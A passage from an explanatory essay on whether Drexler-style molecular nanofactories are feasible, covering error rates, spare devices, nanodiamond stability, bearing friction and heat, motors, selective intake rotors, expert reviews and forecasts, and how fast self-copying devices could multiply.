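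Their failures also suggest that such a routine would be hard to write. Of the 24 failed carbon placements, 11 left one-off features that the researchers couldn't trace to any particular reaction. A hydrogen-adding tool might fix a missing hydrogen atom, but nobody can plan a repair for a feature they can't identify. Discarding the whole piece may be the only option.

Supporters disagree about how much checking a factory should do. Drexler included mechanical measuring devices in *Nanosystems* and discussed how repeating measurements makes them more reliable. If each reading is wrong 1% of the time, the majority of three independent readings is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Phoenix avoided sensing wherever possible, because optical sensors and electromagnets don't work at this scale, other sensors may be too bulky or complex, and software handles ambiguous data poorly. Almost everything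 in his factory follows a fixed sequence without feedback. This makes the factory much simpler to control, but its chemistry has to be extremely reliable from the start.

### Building small and discarding the failures

A manufacturer can also make small blocks, test them and join only the good ones. With an error rate of 0.01% per step, close to what ribosomes achieve, about 90% of 1,000-step blocks are good. A machine that needs a million steps would almost never come out right if built in one piece, but a factory could make about 1,105 blocks, discard the 105 or so bad ones, about a tenth of the material, and join the remaining thousand.

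But the test has to be very good. If it passed 1% of the bad blocks, an assembly of a thousand would contain one bad block on average, and only about a third of assemblies would have none. If each of the 999 joins in a chain of a thousand blocks also had a 0.01% chance of failing, another tenth of the assemblies would be lost.

The method also needs a fairly low initial error rate. At 7% per step, nearly half of all ten-step blocks are good, which is tolerable. But a good 100-step block would take about 1,400 attempts, so the factory would have to use tiny blocks and join very many of them.

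Joining larger blocks should take less precision than placing atoms. Phoenix designed ridges that interlock when two blocks come together, and calculated that ridges 100 nanometres high would tolerate an alignment error of 50 nanometres. Phoenix estimates that the smallest of these joints would have about 47% of the tensile strength of solid diamond, and a larger version 68%.

Chemists discard huge numbers of faulty molecules whenever they purify a product, and chip makers test their chips and throw away the bad ones. CBN's scientists do something similar with their tools, using only the molecules that give a clear image. But nobody has made a batch of blocks by mechanosynthesis, discarded the bad ones and joined the rest.

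### Adding spare machines

Phoenix's factory also has spares. Nine devices do the work of eight, so one can break without stopping production, and nine of these groups do the work of eight groups. This pattern covers four levels, so the factory needs 6,561 devices for every 4,096 blocks, 60% more than the minimum.

The spares are well worth including if the devices are fairly reliable. Suppose each device has a 1% chance of being broken. A group of nine fails only if two or more of its members are broken, which happens about 0.34% of the time. The failure rate falls to about 0.04% at the next level and roughly one in 700 million by the fourth. If each device has a 10% chance of being broken, however, 23% of the first groups fail, then 64% of the next, and the spares make matters worse. They reduce failures only if a device's chance of being broken is below about 3%.

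Phoenix added the spares mainly to cope with radiation, which would break some devices however well they were made. The spares could also make up for devices that make bad blocks, if the factory can recognise a bad block. But if one misplaced atom were enough to spoil a 200-nanometre cubic block, keeping the failure rate below 3% would require an error rate of about one atom in 40 billion. Blocks that work with a few atoms out of place would allow a far higher error rate, so the number of flaws a part can tolerate matters as much as how accurately a tool can place atoms.

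Engineers routinely use spares in computer memory and aircraft controls, though nobody has tried them with molecular fabricators. The arithmetic holds only if the devices fail independently. If a reaction tends to go wrong at a sharp corner, every device that builds that corner, including the spares, is prone to the same mistake.

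## Would machines made of such parts hold together and run?

A factory could place every atom correctly and still fail, because its parts might change shape afterwards or overheat as they moved. In late 2005, Richard Jones listed six challenges, including four of this kind: whether the parts are stable, how much friction they produce, what drives them and how raw material gets in. The other two are thermal wobble and how to get from present-day tools to such a factory. Jones told readers of Soft Machines to treat the list as a referee's report on a $50 million research proposal. He wrote that he would reject the proposal but award $2 million for preliminary studies.

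### Why small diamonds can turn into graphite

Diamond is not the most stable form of carbon. Under everyday conditions graphite is lower in energy by about 0.03 eV per atom, so any diamond could release energy by turning into graphite. Diamonds last because many strong bonds would have to break first. A structure like this, which could reach a lower energy but has a barrier in the way, is called metastable. How long it lasts depends on the height of the barrier, E:

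average time before a site changes ≈ 10^−13 seconds × e^(E/k_B T)

The first factor is roughly the time of one atomic vibration, and each vibration is a chance to cross the barrier. At 300 K, a barrier of 1 eV holds for less than two hours and a barrier of 1.5 eV for about 50,000 years. But in a machine with a billion sites that each have a 1.5 eV barrier, the first change would come in about 26 minutes. Warming the machine to 400 K would cut the 50,000 years to nine days, which is why Jones linked stability to friction.

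The surface is the weak point, and very small parts have a lot of surface for their volume. Jones explained that designers had drawn their gears and bearings with software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. Experiments on clean surfaces rarely confirm this, because the atoms rearrange. Some small diamond clusters are most stable with a coating of graphite-like carbon. Many of the proposed parts also contain strained bonds. Stretching a carbon–carbon bond by 10% stores about 0.3 eV, and if all of that energy went into lowering the barrier to a change at that site, the change would happen about 100,000 times sooner.

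The best reply to Jones is that covering the surface with hydrogen leaves no dangling bonds. Tarasov, Izotova and colleagues, including Robert Freitas, tested this with quantum-chemical calculations in *Structural stability of clean, passivated, and partially dehydrogenated cuboid and octahedral nanodiamonds* (2011). In the calculations, hydrogen-covered blocks and octahedra up to two nanometres across, with roughly 900 to 1,800 atoms, kept the diamond structure. Without hydrogen, the octahedra and the smallest blocks rearranged into graphite-like shells, some with a diamond core. So Jones was right about bare clusters, but hydrogen prevents the problem in these simple shapes.

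A builder also has to remove some hydrogen to add carbon. Tarasov and colleagues found that at least three neighbouring hydrogen atoms can be removed without disturbing the lattice underneath, even on the face most likely to turn into graphite. Later calculations of the same kind showed that hydrogen-covered diamonds with ledges, steps and corners are stable too.

None of these shapes is a gear. A commenter on Jones's blog argued that successful calculations of a carbon-placing tool had largely answered the stability problem. Jones replied that one workable reaction doesn't show that rotors and gears, or their half-built versions, are stable. He expected the constraints to apply to shapes that depart from simple, compact clusters. Later calculations are consistent with this, because they have mostly covered compact shapes.

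Simulations of moving parts often can't show whether the parts would hold together. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*, simulated a diamond rotor and its housing, 10,345 atoms in all, with software that keeps every initial bond intact, so the simulated rotor could not have fallen apart. They had to argue for its stability separately, citing quantum-chemical calculations for hydrogen-covered diamond and experiments in which similar chains of carbon atoms serve as axles.

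### How sliding becomes heat

Small machines have more surface relative to their volume for friction to act on. The American Physical Society's *Tiny Machines* explains that a cube with sides of length s has a surface-to-volume ratio of 6/s. A cubic centimetre of 10-nanometre parts therefore has a million times the surface of a solid cube of the same volume. Jones noted that friction and sticking already ruin many of the much larger machines that engineers etch from silicon.

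Friction between perfect surfaces comes from energy leaking out of the intended motion into random vibration of the atoms, which is heat, and not from grit or scraping. Singer (1994), in *Friction and energy dissipation at the atomic scale*, describes a simple model in which one atom hangs from a spring while a row of atoms slides past underneath. If the row interacts strongly with the atom, the spring stretches until the atom suddenly snaps into the next hollow and vibrates, and the vibration spreads into the solid. If the interaction is weak, the atom rides smoothly over each bump and returns on the way down the energy it took on the way up.

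A stiff spring also prevents snapping. For evenly spaced bumps of height V₀ and spacing a, the atom moves smoothly if the spring's stiffness k satisfies

k > 2π²V₀/a²

With bumps 0.1 eV high and 0.25 nanometres apart, the threshold stiffness is about 5 newtons per metre. Stiffness therefore reduces friction as well as wobble.

Even smooth sliding loses some energy, because the passing bumps shake the atoms they meet. The resulting drag is proportional to speed, so a machine that runs at half speed produces a quarter of the heat per second and half the heat per task. With plucking, each snap releases about the same energy however slowly the surfaces move, so running the machine slowly reduces its power consumption but not the heat it makes per task.

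The disagreement over *Nanosystems* is largely about which kind of friction its machines would have. Drexler's estimates assume smooth sliding. Jones objected that they come out "much too low" wherever anyone can compare them directly with simulations, and cited 1992 simulations by Judith Harrison and colleagues of two hydrogen-covered diamond surfaces. The friction in those simulations depended on the direction of sliding and hardly changed with speed, as one would expect from plucking. *Investigation of the atomic-scale friction and energy dissipation in diamond* (Harrison, White and colleagues, 1995) traced the lost energy to vibration and rotation in the layers of atoms next to the contact.

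But Harrison's two surfaces had the same pattern of atoms, so many atoms could climb their bumps and snap down at the same time. If the patterns don't match, some atoms climb while others descend, and the forces nearly cancel. Physicists in the Netherlands demonstrated this in 2004 by dragging a flake of graphite across a graphite crystal. Friction was high when the two lattices lined up and less than a tenth as high when the flake was turned out of line. Jones accepted that clean diamond surfaces should also slide very easily, especially when their lattices are unrelated.

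A designer can choose mismatched surfaces for a bearing, but gears are harder because their teeth have to interlock. J. Storrs Hall presented simulations of both at the 2005 Nottingham debate, which Scott and colleagues transcribed. A simulated sleeve bearing spinning about a billion times a second needed almost no torque once it reached full speed. A planetary gear was over 90% efficient in the right operating range, but its shafts were elastic and it "rang", with its output speed swinging up and down.

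Hall compared the ringing to echoes in an electrical cable, which engineers suppress by absorbing the signal at the end. Jones thought at least one of Nanorex's simulations showed energy leaking into vibration "rather clearly". Hall's remedy would steady the gear but turn the vibration into heat, so the energy would still be lost.

### Measuring the drag on a bearing

Hogg and colleagues made the most useful check on Drexler's figures. They simulated one carbon nanotube spinning inside another at room temperature. The simplest way to find the drag is to watch the inner tube slow down, but a really good bearing slows too little during an affordable simulation. So they measured its jitter instead. As in Jones's equation for machines in water, friction and jitter have the same cause, which here is the vibrating atoms of the bearing's own housing. The two are therefore linked:

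(strength of the random kicks)² = 2k_B T J γ

J is the rotor's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to spin up, and γ is the rate at which drag slows it. Anyone who knows the kicks can calculate the drag. For the nanotubes, both methods were practical and gave nearly the same slowing time, just over two nanoseconds.

Their result implies that a bearing of this size whose surface moves at one metre a second would turn about 8 × 10^−15 watts into heat. Drexler estimated about 2 × 10^−14 watts for a small sleeve bearing at the same speed. The bearings differ in size and material, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests Drexler's figure is reasonable for a smooth, mismatched contact.

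Hogg and colleagues also tried a joint with no sliding surfaces. The diamond rotor hangs between two short chains of carbon atoms and turns about single bonds, as some small molecules do naturally. The joint had 120 times less drag than the nanotubes. Neighbouring atoms create an energy barrier as they pass each other, but it is only about a fifth of k_B T.

People sympathetic to Drexler's programme ran these simulations, which still hold part of each machine fixed, a practice Jones criticised in earlier work. For the rotor, 514 atoms in the stem of the housing couldn't move. A complete machine would also lose energy in other ways. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018), which proposes a computer built from such joints, estimates that one logic element with several joints would lose about ten times as much energy as a single joint. It adds that nearby rotors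 could affect each other's losses.

Experiments support parts of this picture. Covering diamond with hydrogen reduces its friction, and replacing the hydrogen with deuterium, which is twice as heavy, cut friction by about another 20% in measurements with an atomic force microscope. Some contamination may also be harmless. *Friction between diamond surfaces in the presence of small 3rd-body molecules* (Perry and Harrison, 1997) simulated small hydrocarbon molecules trapped between two diamond faces and found that they generally reduced friction, though the same molecules might jam the teeth of a tightly fitting gear.

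### How hot would it get?

A machine with one bearing in every cube 10 nanometres wide would have 10^18 bearings per cubic centimetre. At Drexler's figure of 2 × 10^−14 watts per bearing when sliding at one metre a second, each cubic centimetre would produce 20 kilowatts of heat, about as much as ten electric kettles.

*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists among the book's headline claims that a cooling system could remove about 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre at room temperature. If so, the bearings would be within the limit, but plucking friction would push them over it. The last column below assumes a load of one billionth of a newton on each bearing and a friction coefficient of 0.1, which is typical of oiled steel.

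| Sliding speed | Heat per cubic centimetre, smooth drag | Heat per cubic centimetre, plucking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | 20 kilowatts | 100 megawatts |
| 10 centimetres per second | 200 watts | 10 megawatts |
| 1 centimetre per second | 2 watts | 1 megawatt |
| 1 millimetre per second | 0.02 watts | 100 kilowatts |

With smooth contacts, the machine's heat would stay well below the cooling limit at 10 centimetres a second, Drexler's example speed for a conveyor. If every bearing plucked, the machine would have to slow to a millimetre a second to stay within even this very ambitious limit. A real machine could contain both kinds of contact. If only one bearing in a thousand plucked, those bearings would produce about 10 kilowatts of heat at 10 centimetres a second, compared with 200 watts from all the others.

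### Drexler's motor

A motor on this scale could in principle be extremely powerful for its size. *Nanosystems* gives a power density of more than 10^15 watts per cubic metre (a megawatt per cubic millimetre) for its electrostatic motor. Freitas uses a lower figure, about 4 × 10^14, and an efficiency above 99%. By his account, commercially available micromachined motors of the 1990s had power densities of 10^4 to 10^5 watts per cubic metre.

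A solid block of Drexler's motors would overheat at full power. If 1% of the energy became heat, a cubic millimetre would produce 10 kilowatts, a hundred times what the cooling system could remove. Foresight Institute's *More energy* quotes Drexler as writing that cooling would presumably rule out steady operation of a cubic metre of these devices. Motors could still fill about 1% of a machine's volume, and a factory wouldn't need more.

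Jones had a different complaint, which was that the design is only an outline. It resembles a Van de Graaff generator running backwards. In the generator, a moving belt carries electric charge to a metal dome and builds up a high voltage. In the motor, the voltage moves the charge, and the charge carries the rotor with it:

1. A conducting patch on the rotor's rim passes close to an electrode made of a different material. Materials differ in how tightly they hold electrons, a property called the work function, so electrons cross the gap and the patch becomes charged.
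2. The supply voltage pulls the charged patch round towards the other side of the motor.
3. The patch passes a second electrode, of another material, and its charge changes again, so that the voltage keeps pulling it in the direction of rotation.

The patch and the electrode mustn't touch, because clean metal surfaces would stick together. Electrons have to cross the gap by tunnelling, as they do in an STM, so the current depends very sharply on the gap's width. A patch that passes 0.2 nanometres too far away gets a hundredth of the current and may not charge in time, while one that passes too close may stick. A rim that is slightly out of round would do more harm than heat. Heat typically makes a mount with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobble by 0.02 nanometres, which changes the current by about 60% at any moment, but much of this averages out over many vibrations.

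Jones also pointed out that Drexler had not said which materials to use, and that metal surfaces tend to rearrange. There is no obvious reason why suitable materials couldn't exist, but a designer has to find a combination that has the right work functions and stable surfaces and that can feasibly be built.

Commenters on Soft Machines suggested avoiding the motor. An electrostatic switch could push a lever back and forth, a laser could supply the energy, or diamond rods could carry motion in from a larger machine outside. Any one of these would be enough to keep a factory running, though depending on outside machinery would make the factory bulkier and add one more thing it can't copy.

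In 2003 the physicist Alex Zettl's group at Berkeley made an electric motor of roughly the right size, 500 nanometres across. APS explains that friction would have overwhelmed the electric forces in a conventional design at that size, so the group mounted a metal rotor on a carbon nanotube, whose nested shells served as the bearing. The motor shows that electric forces can turn a rotor this small on a low-friction bearing. But it doesn't test Drexler's design, because its electrodes sit on a silicon chip and it has no tunnelling contacts. Rintamaki wrote in 2024 that nobody had made a motor of any kind by mechanosynthesis.

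### Letting in acetylene but not water

The reactive tools in a nanofactory need an almost perfect vacuum, yet the factory has to take in raw material continuously. A stray water molecule at room temperature moves at about 600 metres a second. In a chamber 200 nanometres wide, it would cross about three billion times a second and would soon hit a radical on one of the tools.

Drexler's answer is the sorting rotor, whose pockets pick up molecules from a solution on one side and release them on the other. At Nottingham, David Forrest of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing described the pockets as having "selective stickiness". Shape alone can't keep water out, because water is smaller than acetylene and would fit in the same pocket. The pocket has to bind acetylene firmly enough to carry it round, but water so weakly that it falls out before the rotor closes the pocket off. If acetylene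 binds 0.3 eV more strongly than water, and both are equally common in the solution, about 100,000 pockets will carry acetylene for each one that carries water.

That would not be nearly good enough, because a device that takes in a million molecules a second would receive about ten water molecules every second. One commenter on Jones's blog proposed a "six sigma" standard of purity, which in manufacturing usually means 3.4 faults per million, but this would still let in three or four a second.

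Rotors can work in series, though, each cleaning the output of the last. Three stages that each cut the water 100,000-fold would reduce it to one part in 10^15, so a device would take in one stray molecule about every 32 years. After a year, roughly 3% of devices would have received one. If a single stray molecule ruined a device, that would be about the share of failures at which the spares in Phoenix's factory stopped helping, so the factory would need repairs, replacement parts or a fourth stage.

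Jones asked for a valve that excludes water and oxygen "with 100% efficiency". In the comments he explained that perfect separation is thermodynamically impossible because it would take infinite energy. A factory would need only near-perfect separation, which thermodynamics allows and which takes little energy. Keeping a molecule 10^15 times rarer inside than outside takes at least k_B T × ln(10^15), or about 0.9 eV, for each one that the machinery pushes back out.

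Supporters cited the pumps in cell membranes as evidence that a selective intake is possible. The calcium pump, for example, moves calcium across a membrane and mostly leaves sodium behind. Jones gave two reasons to doubt the comparison. The pumps are soft and work by changing shape, which a rigid rotor can't do. They also occasionally let the wrong ion through, which does a cell little harm. The second reason is more serious for a diamond factory, because its tools react with almost anything that gets in.

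Rigid materials can also be selective. Industry dries gases with zeolites, crystals whose pores are about 0.3 nanometres wide and admit water but not larger molecules. Zeolites could remove most of the water from a nanofactory's acetylene before it reached the first rotor. The rotors would then have less water to keep out, but they would still be needed, since no filter is perfect and, as Jones warned, membranes clog. One commenter suggested building many parallel channels and shutting off the blocked ones.

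No one has shown that a rotor can turn in its housing without leaking. The gap around it has to be narrower than a water molecule but wide enough for the rotor to move, and any dirt in the solution will collect on the outside.

A nanofactory could also move its finished product out of the vacuum through an airlock, as chip makers already do with wafers. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^19 molecules. Pumping it down to a trillionth of atmospheric pressure leaves 25 million, very few compared with the factory's 10^17 devices. Water that clings to the airlock's walls and evaporates later is harder to remove.

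### What the objections rule out

None of the four objections would rule out every machine of this type, and Jones doesn't claim that they would. Ruling them all out would require hydrogen-covered diamond to be unstable in every useful shape, or every moving contact to pluck, and the evidence is against both.

Jones argued in a 2008 article, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, that rigid machines would have almost no economic importance if they worked only in a vacuum at low temperatures. This is a strong objection to a diamond robot that has to work in the bloodstream but a weak one to a factory, because much of chip-making happens in vacuum chambers and the chips work well outside them.

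Stability is better understood as a limit on the shapes a designer can use, and friction as a limit on speed. Compact, hydrogen-covered parts are the safest, and strained rings are the most doubtful. The limit on speed could matter a great deal to anyone hoping to gain power from a nanofactory. If friction from plucking forced the factory in *Nanosystems* to run a thousand times slower, a kilogram of product would take about four months instead of less than three hours.

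The motor and the intake are gaps in the design. Engineers may well be able to fill them, but Drexler's supporters sometimes wrote as though having several possible solutions were the same as having one that works. Jones recalled the physicist Laurence Eaves complaining at Nottingham that supporters kept saying one problem or another wouldn't be a showstopper, when he didn't see any "show-starters".

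## What have reviewers concluded about feasibility?

Since 2003, two national academies, a grant-making organisation and a few independent researchers have tried to judge Drexler's proposal as a whole. None found a law of nature that forbids molecular manufacturing or concluded that it will work. Most complained that evidence was missing or that nobody had a route to building it, and few looked closely at the calculations.

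### Two national academies

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering jointly studied nanotechnology in 2003 and 2004. Many participants at an early workshop thought that self-replicating "nanorobots" were "likely to be physically impossible", according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). None of the later reviews went that far. But this was an opinion voiced at a meeting, and it concerned science-fiction robots, not an enclosed factory.

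The final report, in 2004, was more careful. It found "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in published research, and no interest in developing them from mainstream scientists or industry. This finding describes the published research and leaves open whether physics allows such machines. Open Philanthropy later noted that only two pages of the report dealt with the subject. The report cited the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. It also took an assembler to be a machine that can make any object out of atoms from its surroundings, which is close to the idea in *Engines of Creation* but not to the one in *Nanosystems*.

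The American review included the study of molecular self-assembly that Congress had ordered in 2003. The committee, chaired by the materials scientist James Williams, concluded that self-assembly was feasible, since manufacturers already use it for membranes and simple medical sensors. But simple self-assembly can't correct errors, so the yield falls towards zero as products become more complex. The committee therefore also considered more sophisticated manufacturing, including Drexler's.

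A National Academy of Sciences committee discussed Drexler's work in about four pages of *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee accepted that his arguments use established science and identified no specific mistake in them. It said that the machines he proposed could make large objects only with a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency. (The last condition seems too strict, because an inefficient factory could run more slowly or use more cooling.) Too few of the underlying ideas had been tested for anyone to know whether such figures were attainable. The committee concluded that the machines' range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

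The committee also found no route to building a molecular assembler. A chemist can calculate that a structure would be stable without knowing how to make it, and the committee wrote that Drexler's arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket, and to recent studies of space elevators. It's a good comparison because the two cases turned out differently. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

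### Interviews and forecasts

Open Philanthropy called its 2015 review a "shallow investigation". Nick Beckstead, who had worked with Drexler at Oxford, prepared it mostly from interviews with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, a researcher at MIT. Beckstead did not try to weigh the technical arguments, but reported that there was no scientific consensus and no "generally accepted, published scientific proof or refutation".

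The five interviewees generally thought some form of the technology was feasible in principle, but they disagreed about which form. Moriarty expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. Jones thought it completely unclear how soft machines could lead to hard ones, but couldn't rule it out. Drexler and Phoenix said a system powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The other three expected it to take longer. Because two of the five were leading advocates, the interviews show the range of opinion among people who had studied the idea, but are weak evidence of what scientists in general believed.

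In 2022 Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, attempted to give probabilities. Snodin had a relevant PhD and had spent the equivalent of about nine months' full-time work on the subject. He separated three versions of the technology:

| Version | What it requires | Snodin's estimate that it is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Atomically precise nanoscale machinery that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful products | Certain, because ribosomes do it |
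| Complex | A core system with very stiff parts that works fast in a vacuum and feeds larger and larger assembly machines | About 50% |
| Consequential | A complex system that makes many kinds of high-performance product for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and can make its own weight of them in three days | 5–25% |

Snodin called a system "feasible" if a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build it. The last estimate, 5–25%, is the 50% for the complex version multiplied by a 10–50% chance that a complex system could also be cheap, fast and versatile. A production time of three days is about 26 times slower than the rate in *Nanosystems*, so Snodin gave even a fairly modest version of Drexler's factory at most a one-in-four chance.

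Snodin gave better odds, 20–70%, to a broader category he called advanced nanotechnology, which includes any nanoscale machinery with similar manufacturing power, even if its parts are softer or it relies less on mechanical positioning. If this is feasible, his median date for its arrival was 2110. He also guessed that researchers had done about 10% of the work needed in the previous 35 years. At that pace the rest would take more than 300 years, so the 2110 date depends on research speeding up a great deal.

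Snodin put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 4–5%, and warned that the number was "very made up and not stable". Between 1 and 2 percentage points were for its arriving without help from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The other 3 were for its arriving afterwards:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (the technology is feasible) × 40% (AI then leads to it by 2040) ≈ 3%

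The first input looks much too low as of late 2026. Changing it to 80% and keeping Snodin's other two numbers would raise the forecast from 3% to 16%. The forecast therefore depends more on AI than on anything that has happened in chemistry.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a profile of the subject in the same year. It repeats Snodin's figures of 20–70% and 4–5% and says it is "not clear that atomically precise manufacturing is completely feasible". The profile is based largely on work by Snodin and Open Philanthropy, so it shouldn't count as a third opinion.

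### A physicist's case against diamond

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym examined the diamond research that Freitas and Merkle had led and, unlike the earlier reviewers, worked through one of the tool calculations step by step. The methods seemed sound. But according to the results, two of the carbon-placing tools would fuse if they met tip to tip, and a tool that touched the side of another would pull off its hydrogen. A factory would therefore have to keep its tools apart, as Drexler's design is supposed to do.

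The physicist's larger complaint was that the experiments had stalled on problems that no calculation had predicted. Moriarty, who had run those experiments, said in reply to questions that even getting a clear image of a diamond surface had been hard, and that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble "even a rudimentary 3D structure".

The physicist concluded that a technology can be "not proven to be impossible" and still be far from inevitable, and estimated that at the 2023 rate of research a nanofactory was at least 60 years away, if it could be built at all. In a later discussion, the physicist put the chance of success with diamond at no more than 10%, because a single unworkable step could stop the whole process. That reasoning is a little too pessimistic, since engineers might find a substitute for a step that fails. The physicist was more than 95% confident that something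 self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible if any material is allowed, but didn't know how much more impressive it could be.

No national academy appears to have returned to the question since 2006. The Canadian government has helped fund CBN's experiments in atomically precise fabrication, but this does not mean it has concluded that a nanofactory would work.

### What the new experiments have changed

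The 2023 assessment became outdated fastest. The physicist wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms on a surface had turned out to be too hard, and that the field was "fairly dead". Three years later, Cowie and colleagues reported more than 300 successful placements. The surface was silicon, however, so the pessimism about diamond still stands. CBN had been working throughout but was publishing patents instead of papers, which made the field look less active than it was. Snodin already knew about the project in 2022 but doubted that scanning probes were the best route.

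The 60-year estimate also assumed that research would continue at the same pace. The physicist expected machine learning to speed up slow laboratory jobs such as positioning single molecules, and AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that already does this.

Moriarty's remark about three-dimensional structures is still roughly true. Blue and colleagues present their results as the beginning of three-dimensional control, but their first tool behaved so unpredictably on bare silicon that they could aim for a particular arrangement only in sequences of about five steps or fewer. Cowie and colleagues also leave three-dimensional carbon structures to future work.

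CBN's work should change Snodin's probabilities only modestly. He already regarded the core version as certain, so more evidence for positional chemistry can't raise that probability. CBN's apparatus also doesn't strictly qualify as a core system, because a full-sized microscope does the positioning. The work makes the complex version somewhat more likely by showing that chemists can design tools for stiff materials, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a factory would be cheap or fast.

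As for the academies, the British complaint that industry had no interest is out of date. The American committee said the necessary tools did not exist, and a few now do. But its main conclusion was about how well whole manufacturing systems would perform, and CBN's slow, single-use tools are weak evidence about that. For example, the energy a laboratory uses cooling a microscope to move two atoms doesn't indicate how efficient a factory would be.

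Open Philanthropy's finding that nobody has published an accepted proof or refutation also still holds. No nanofactory was built in the decade that Drexler and Phoenix mentioned, but neither the large investment nor the agreement on a route came either, so their forecast was not tested.

### Why so many experts dismissed the idea

Many scientists spoke as if someone had shown assemblers to be impossible, partly because few of them had studied the proposal. Open Philanthropy found it hard to locate nanoscientists who knew Drexler's work well, and reported that nobody had formally published a comprehensive summary of the criticisms. There was also very little money for research into whether assemblers were possible. In 2013 the Foresight Institute had revenue of about $814,000 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. The US government's nanotechnology programme had a budget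 of more than $1.5 billion for 2015, but no focused effort on molecular manufacturing.

Drexler blamed the slow progress on this lack of agreement and funding, while Jones thought the science was very hard. CBN's results partly support both views. CBN, a dedicated company with more than 40 authors on its carbon paper, did what scattered academic groups had not. But it did so 18 years after Freitas and Merkle published their set of tools, and it has demonstrated only some of the simplest steps.

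Supporters also damaged their own case by exaggerating. *Engines of Creation* promised "virtually any stable pattern" of atoms, and 80,000 Hours still compared the technology to "perfect 3D printers that can produce anything" in 2022. A chemist can reject that claim without reading *Nanosystems*, because many stable structures have no known sequence of reactions that would build them. Drexler has since called the phrase "atom by atom" a "technically inaccurate popularization". Missed dates also hurt the supporters' case. The Nanofactory Collaboration's early timetable had the first three of its four stages finished by 2023 and factories on sale by 2030.

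### Who has to prove what

Scientists also disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. At the Nottingham debate in 2005, Moriarty said that "there has not been a single mechanosynthesis experiment" and that the most basic step, pulling a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, "has to be proved" (quoted in IEEE Spectrum). Barrera and colleagues have since done this on silicon, but Moriarty specified diamond, so his challenge is still open.

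Critics have a good case for putting the burden of proof on supporters. Whenever a critic finds a fault in one design, a supporter can propose another, so the idea could survive indefinitely without anyone building anything. Most research ideas that look good on paper fail in practice, often for reasons that only experimenters discover, as Moriarty's group did with diamond. Supporters were also asking for public money and for governments to change their plans, and such requests normally need more support than the lack of a disproof.

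Drexler answered that feasibility depends on what physical law allows, which calculations can address long before anyone can build the machine. If governments wait for a working device before taking the idea seriously, they may have no time left to prepare. The critics' position is also circular, because a demonstration costs money and funders wanted to see a demonstration first. The National Academy of Sciences committee suggested small proof-of-principle studies, which could avoid this problem and would be useful even if the factory were never built.

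Some supporters accepted much of the burden of proof. The Nanofactory Collaboration began compiling a list of unsolved technical problems in 2001 and added those raised by Moriarty and Jones. It described "constructive skepticism" as essential, and its members knew that the list was probably incomplete.

The evidence someone needs depends on what they are claiming or deciding. A scientist who calls assemblers impossible has to prove it, and Smalley didn't. A company that wants investors for a nanofactory needs much better evidence than anyone has produced. A government deciding whether to monitor the field doesn't need proof either way, because even a few per cent chance that assemblers are feasible could justify paying several people to follow the experiments.

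## How fast could one working device become a large factory?

Suppose an instrument like CBN's could build solid diamond, placing two carbon atoms every ten minutes, including the time to check the result. A diamond cube one micrometre wide, about the size of a bacterium, contains about 1.8 × 10^11 atoms. The instrument would take about 1.7 million years to build it.

*Nanosystems* assumes about a million operations a second, which is 600 million times faster. At that rate, one device would finish the cube in about a day, but making anything big enough to see would still require a huge number of devices.

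### Where the devices would come from

Engineers can put many probes on one instrument. Around 2000, IBM built a prototype data store called Millipede, whose 1,024 probes sat on a single chip and wrote data by pressing dents into plastic. If a thousand probes could each place two carbon atoms every ten minutes, the cube would take about 1,700 years. At the same rate, making one gram a year would require about 5 × 10^17 probes, far more than anyone could build and wire up. Chemists can make that many identical molecules in a flask, as Leigh's group did, but the flask doesn't contain the machinery to position them.

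The other approach is to have devices build more devices. Freitas and Merkle describe a simple version called exponential assembly, which uses tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces. One arm builds a second, the two build two more, and the number keeps doubling until arms cover both surfaces. The arms only assemble parts already made by lithography, the process that prints patterns on computer chips. They also need outside power and computer control.

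Phoenix's tabletop factory needs about 10^17 devices. A single device building one every 1,000 seconds would take about three trillion years to make them all. If every new device also built devices at that rate, it would take 57 doublings, or about 16 hours.

This kind of growth is fast only if each device is small, because the time a device needs to make its own mass is

atoms in the device ÷ atoms it places per second

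Drexler's arm has about four million atoms and would place about a million a second, so it would handle its own mass in about four seconds. But the arm can't work alone. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated that a complete self-copying device with two such arms and a simple computer would need at least 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. Driving the arms a hundred times faster might cut this to one second, but Freitas thought the extra heat and errors made that unrealistic. A ten-kilogram microscope that places two atoms every ten minutes would need about 5 × 10^21 years to handle its own mass. Running the microscope faster won't make up that difference, so the positioning machinery has to be smaller too.

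### How much a computer can already do

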